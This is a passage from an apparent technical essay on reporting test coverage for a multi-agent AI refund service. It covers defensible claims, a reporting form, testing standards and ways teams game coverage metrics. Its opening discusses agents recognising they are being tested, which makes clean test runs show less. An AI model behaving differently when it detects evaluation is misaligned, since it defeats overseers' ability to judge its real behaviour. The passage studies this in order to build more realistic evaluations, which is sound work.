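$$p_{\max} = \frac{9.5\%}{1-r}$$

If the agent recognises half of the runs, the limit doubles to 19%. If it recognises nine in ten, the limit is 95%, so the 30 clean runs show almost nothing. Nobody can measure *r* reliably, because an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. More tests of the same kind would help only to the extent that the agent fails to recognise them.

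More realistic tests are a better remedy. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly and colleagues, 2026) also describes a test setup whose records none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use.

Tools are the hardest part to make realistic, since a test must not pay real refunds. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tool results for replayed coding tasks, then had another model pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. The second model wrongly chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, once the simulator could use the original record, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services.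 The refund team could do much the same with old customer messages and a simulated payment system based on past responses, including slow responses and errors.

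## Which coverage claims can be defended, and how should they be reported?

The refund company will eventually have to describe its tests to someone, such as an auditor or its own board. It could make careful or reckless claims about the same 270 runs. A claim is more reckless the more it requires the reader to accept beyond what is in the logs.

### Four kinds of claim

| What backs the claim | Example |
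|---|---|
| The test record | "Each of the 54 pairs of settings ran together at least 26 times." "In all nine tested configurations, the coordinator handed cases to the specialist and got some back." |
| The record and statistics | "With 95% confidence, none of the nine tested configurations fails on more than 17.3% of messages like November's." |
| The record, statistics and an assumption | "If one or two settings trigger every failure, and do so equally often wherever they appear, no configuration fails on more than 18.4% of such messages." |
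| Nothing | "The refund service is fully tested." |

Anyone with the logs can check the claims in the first row. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, build an evaluation method around this property. Experts break each requirement into criteria that a single response can meet or fail, and coverage is the share of criteria with a recorded verdict. If nobody can trace a criterion to its verdict, the claim that the tests covered it is false. Such a count needs no error bars, but the pass rate does, because the prompts that ran are only a sample of the possible prompts.

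The claim in the third row covers all 81 configurations only if the reader accepts its assumption. A sceptical reader may well reject that assumption, because one of the JHipster faults depended on four settings. Stating the assumption lets readers decide whether to accept it.

Most bad claims have a defensible version:

| Claim | Problem | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| "The refund service is fully tested." | No list of what there was to test | "Nine of the 81 configurations each completed 30 test runs with no confirmed failure." |
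| "Our tests cover 95% of risks." | Nobody has a list of all the risks | "Our tests include at least one example of eight of the nine situations on our list." |
| "Coverage is 100%." | 100% of what? | "The tests ran all 54 pairs of settings and 36 of the 108 triples." |
| "Every pair passed, so every configuration works." | Hides an assumption | The third example in the table above |

The corrected versions also prevent the common misuse of comparing two products by their percentages. Hollek and colleagues allow a comparison only when both figures refer to the same declared set. A rival that has run all 20 of its pairs hasn't necessarily tested more thoroughly than a company that has run 51 of 54.

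### The form, filled in for the refund service

A coverage report needs ten fields. Here they are for the nine-row array, with invented but plausible entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Declared space and version | Settings table version 4, 1 December 2026: three coordinator models, three specialist models, three prompts, three tool sets (81 configurations). An appendix gives exact model versions, provider, harness version and prompt texts. |
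| Exclusions and reasons | Provider Y: operators can't select it yet. Other languages: a filter passes these messages to a person, and the filter has its own report. Attackers who control an agent or the harness: the security team tests for these. |
| Criterion and strength | All pairs of settings (strength 2). In each tested configuration, all hand-offs, allowed tool calls and forbidden calls. |
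| What counts as exercised | Pair: the log shows both settings in force and both agents at work. Hand-off or allowed call: it appears in the log. Forbidden call: the agent had a real chance to make it. |
| Runs per configuration | 30 in each of nine configurations, 2 to 4 December. Both agents worked on at least 26 of each 30. |
| Oracle and its error rates | A model with a checklist, which caught 40 of 50 known failures. It flagged 14 of the 270 runs, and a person found no real failure in them. |
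| Source of scenarios | Random opening messages from November's traffic, with a simulated customer and payment system. On row 6 only, extra tests of three kinds of request, each in Spanish, with payments down and with a customer's assistant. |
| What stayed uncovered | 72 triples (listed in an appendix). Row 7 never sent an email. The coordinator never had a real chance to send one. No customer's assistant argued for a late refund. |
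| Share of real use | The nine configurations handled 62% of November's cases. |
| Changes that void the result | A new model version, prompt or tool voids the rows that include it. A new harness version voids everything. The report lapses on 31 January 2027. |

The results then fit in a short list:

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Pairs of settings | 54 of 54 |
| Triples of settings | 36 of 108 |
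| Hand-offs | 18 of 18 |
| Allowed tool calls | 17 of 18 |
| Forbidden calls with a real chance | 15 of 18 |
| Situations in the extra tests | 8 of 9 |
| Confirmed failures | 0 in 270 runs, 0 in the extra tests |
| Limit for each tested configuration | 17.3% |
| Limit across all customers | 48.7% |

The 17.3% allows for an imperfect judge. Since the judge caught 40 of 50 known failures, its true detection rate could be as low as 67%. Splitting the 5% chance of error equally between the judge's figure and luck in the runs gives

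$$\frac{1 - 0.025^{1/30}}{0.67} \approx 17.3\%$$

This limit holds for all nine configurations at once only because the team decided before testing not to claim it if they confirmed any failures. It also depends on the 50 known failures resembling the ones the service would produce in real use. The 48.7% limit is calculated as if the untested 38% of use always failed, and it holds only if customers of every configuration send similar messages. Both limits depend on the agents behaving in tests as they do with customers.

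Few people will read all of this, so the first page needs a plain summary: "In December 2026 we tested nine of the refund service's 81 configurations, which together include every pair of settings, and confirmed no failures in 270 runs. Those nine handle 62% of cases. We have not tested the other 72 configurations."

The team should also keep the evidence behind the form. Menzo and colleagues save each run's log, output, grading evidence and the settings actually used, and record whether the infrastructure worked, so they can re-grade old runs without repeating them. If the refund team learns in January that its judge never detects premature promises, it can re-grade the same 270 runs with a better judge.

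### What standards and checklists already require

Standards for ordinary software already provide much of the form for reporting coverage. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4 (2015), the international standard on test techniques, specifies what to count in the denominator for each technique. Its pairwise example is a travel form with three destinations, three classes and two kinds of seat, and nine tests cover all 21 pairs of values.

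The standard also shows why a report has to name its criterion. One of its techniques, base choice testing, changes one setting at a time from a default. The refund service's nine base choice tests achieve 100% base choice coverage but only 56% pairwise coverage. The standard defines no items to count for error guessing, in which experienced testers try whatever they suspect will break. Those tests therefore can't have a coverage percentage, even though they may be the most productive a team runs.

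A claim to conform to ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4 can mean very little by itself, because the draft second edition, *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 4* (2020), lets an organisation claim full conformance after choosing a single technique. An organisation that departs from the requirements must call its conformance "tailored" and record its reasons and any risks. The exclusions field in the form follows the same idea.

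ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) explains how to apply the 29119 series to AI and includes clauses on common and specialist coverage measures. However, it makes only the series' parts on test processes and documentation binding. Part 4 of the series, which contains the coverage formulas, is a source of techniques that testers can use.

Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, is stricter and sets the required coverage by how bad a failure would be. Tests must run every statement if a failure could have major consequences, and every outcome of every decision if the consequences could be hazardous. If they could be catastrophic, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Engineers must base the tests on the requirements and account for any code the tests leave uncovered, which may reveal a missing test, a missing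 requirement or code that shouldn't be there. This duty to account for uncovered code is the best precedent for listing what stayed uncovered.

A single percentage can also make a test set look worse than it is. The spacecraft tests fully covered only 82% of the pairs of variables, but NIST adds that they covered at least three-quarters of the combinations for about 98% of the pairs, so most of the gaps were small.

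Government guidance on evaluating AI is newer and mostly concerns models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* was a draft open for comment until March 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This document asks evaluators to specify what they measure, acknowledge what they exclude and check automatic scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. It does not cover tests of agents, though it says many of the practices should apply to them. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rely on unstated assumptions or misestimate uncertainty.

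Checklists written for agents cover what ran in more detail. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports whose scores were about ten points apart for nominally the same model on the same benchmark. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which score to cite. The reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime.

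They then scored papers on five things: the benchmark and its version, the harness, the model settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older question-and-answer benchmarks. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models or a fixed identifier for the test environment. One person did all the scoring, so the exact scores are uncertain, but anyone can easily check what the papers left out. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also ask for the date of each run, since the model behind a name can change. The refund report has an expiry date for the same reason.

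*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a minimum standard that suits multi-agent systems better. It covers the harness with any subagents, repeated trials, the severity of failures, and an archive of what the agents did. It also distinguishes between actions that an agent attempted, completed, completed within policy, and completed with outside verification. For example, an agent can complete a refund that violates policy. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) adds a declaration of the boundary conditions tested, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for evaluators to commit to a reporting plan before they see results.

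Authors often don't release what others would need to check a run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that 83% of 24 AI research systems had released code, but only 38% had released random seeds or run logs.

The documents that AI developers publish with new models are the hardest to use for this purpose. According to Gringras, the vast majority of the safety benchmarks in such model cards test a model without a harness. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did mention one harness, Codex, in which extra instructions reduce a known weakness. The scoring method also matters, because in Gringras's experiments, replacing the model judge with a keyword check for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings.

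The ten fields are therefore mostly borrowed:

| Field | Existing source |
|---|---|
| Declared space and version | Hollek and colleagues. Moghadasi and Ghaderi and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* require the configuration that ran, but not the range of possible ones. |
| Exclusions and reasons | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (exclusions); the draft by ISO/IEC/IEEE (reasons for tailoring) |
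| Criterion and strength | ISO/IEC/IEEE; DO-178C; Hollek and colleagues |
| What counts as exercised | ISO/IEC/IEEE; DO-178C; Hollek and colleagues |
| Runs per configuration | *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*; Moghadasi and Ghaderi (how to combine repeated attempts) |
| Oracle and its error rates | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (check against people); Moghadasi and Ghaderi (version of the grader) |
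| Source of scenarios | Hollek and colleagues |
| What stayed uncovered | DO-178C; Hollek and colleagues |
| Share of real use | Not a field in any of these |
| Changes that void the result | Not a field in any of these, though version records help readers notice changes |

Testing standards compare what ran with everything that could have run, while the agent checklists describe only what ran, but in much more detail. A product with 81 configurations needs both the comparison and the detail. The last two fields matter a great deal for a service that people keep using and changing, and less for a benchmark paper, which describes a finished experiment.

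### If the number becomes a target

Once a manager sets a coverage goal, the team has a reason to reach it with the least effort. It can drop a model from the declared list, merge two prompts, or add runs that exercise a pair without checking anything difficult.

Weights add another temptation. In the method by Hollek and colleagues, experts give each criterion a weight according to how harmful a failure would be:

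$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{total weight of criteria with a verdict}}{\text{total weight of all criteria}}$$

Suppose the 30-day rule has a weight of 5 and two rules about politeness have a weight of 1 each. Testing only the 30-day rule gives weighted coverage of 5/7, or 71%, compared with 33% if all three rules count equally. The higher figure is reasonable because the 30-day rule matters most. But a team that chose its weights after testing could give the most weight to whatever it had already covered. Hollek and colleagues therefore fix the weights and the declared set before any test runs.

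A verdict of "cannot be determined" also counts as covered in their method, so a team could reach 100% coverage without learning whether the system meets a single criterion. For this reason, the researchers always report the shares of passes, failures and undetermined verdicts beside the coverage figure, and never merge them into one score.

Gringras gives another reason to distrust merged scores. A single safety score built from four benchmarks had an estimated reliability of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. This makes the score a poor basis for release decisions.

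The refund company can make its coverage figure harder to game by publishing every change to the denominator. If it removes prompt 3 from the list, its next report should give the old and new totals and the reason for the change.

It can also let an outsider pick a few untested configurations at random after the team has finished. If 18 of the 72 are faulty, a sample of five has a 77% chance of including at least one faulty configuration. If only seven are faulty, the chance is 41%. The team doesn't know in advance which configurations will be picked, so the easiest way to do well is to make them all work. Each of the five still needs enough runs to reveal a fault if it has one.

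These measures don't remove the incentive. If a company ties bonuses to pair coverage, its testers will raise pair coverage and perhaps improve little else. Coverage is safer for deciding what to test next than for judging how well the testers have done.

### Does a long form give false comfort?

A company could fill in all ten fields honestly for a service that nobody should use, yet a busy reader may take the report's thoroughness as a sign of safety. In their own audit, Moghadasi and Ghaderi score what a paper discloses and do not claim that disclosure makes the result trustworthy.

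For the refund service, though, the completed form is much less reassuring than a slogan would be, mostly because it includes figures that a slogan would leave out. It shows that 270 runs without a confirmed failure still leave a limit of 17.3% for the tested configurations and no limit for the rest. The front page should therefore include the number of untested configurations, and the list of gaps should come before any appendix.

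Reports also need a rule for blank fields. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a public collection of AI evaluations, treats each published result as a claim and each missing field as a claim that nobody has made. Under this rule, a report that omits its oracle's error rates makes no claim about failure rates, however many clean runs it lists. The rule is easy to apply and gives companies a reason to fill in fields they would rather leave blank.

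The form can't protect against a false entry. For audits with binding results, Hollek and colleagues require the organisation running the evaluation to be separate from the one whose system is under test. They also require a domain expert to confirm that the criteria were appropriate and the evidence sufficient. For the refund company, an outsider should at least recount the pairs from the logs and read a sample of transcripts, and the company's own staff could do the rest.

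### Dividing the claim between vendor and operator

Suppose the company sells its refund service to shops, and each shop chooses its own settings. The company may not know which settings the shops choose, and it can't test prompts they write themselves. This is a strong objection to a single coverage claim for the product, but a much weaker one if the company and the shop operating the service each make a separate claim.

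The vendor can test across the settings it offers. It can also publish the list of tested configurations in a form that software can read, so that the settings page can show each shop where it stands:

| Shop's configuration | What the vendor's tests support | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator B, specialist C, prompt 1, all tools | This is row 6. It had 30 runs and no confirmed failures. | Test on its own messages and policy |
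| Coordinator A, specialist C, prompt 3, all tools | All six pairs ran, but never together | Test the whole configuration before launch |
| Coordinator A, specialist C, the shop's own prompt, all tools | Three of six pairs ran, and the prompt is outside the declared space | Treat the configuration as new and test it fully |

The shop has much less to test than the vendor, usually one configuration instead of 81. If a person reads every transcript and finds no failures, 59 runs bring the upper limit on that configuration's failure rate down to 5%. At a minute each, the runs take about an hour, plus the time to read the transcripts. The shop also has its real messages and refund policy, which the vendor lacks. A vendor's judge that accepts refunds up to day 30 would pass wrong answers in a shop that allows only 14 days.

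The 48.7% limit is an average over all customers, so it is almost irrelevant to an individual shop. A shop in row 6 has a limit of 17.3%, and a shop in an untested configuration has no limit until somebody tests that configuration. If the vendor doesn't collect usage data, it should write "unknown" under "share of real use" and leave out the overall limit.

The responsibilities divide as follows:

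| | Vendor | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Declared space | Lists the settings it supports | Records the settings it uses and anything it adds |
| Tests | Covers pairs of settings, hand-offs and permission checks | Runs its own configuration on its own messages |
| Oracle | Supplies a judge with known error rates | Adapts it to the shop's policy and checks it again |
| Changes | Announces every new harness, prompt or model version in advance | Retests before accepting the change, and after its own edits |

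Neither the vendor nor the shop controls everything. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs completely, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open environments where nobody is in charge. Their framework identifies who can act on each risk. The company that hosts model C can change it without asking the vendor or the shop, so the vendor should buy access to a fixed version where one exists, or at least get a contractual promise of notice before changes. None of these three companies controls a customer's own shopping assistant. The vendor and the shop can test how the service responds to a few such assistants, but the report should name the ones they used, because later customers may bring different ones.
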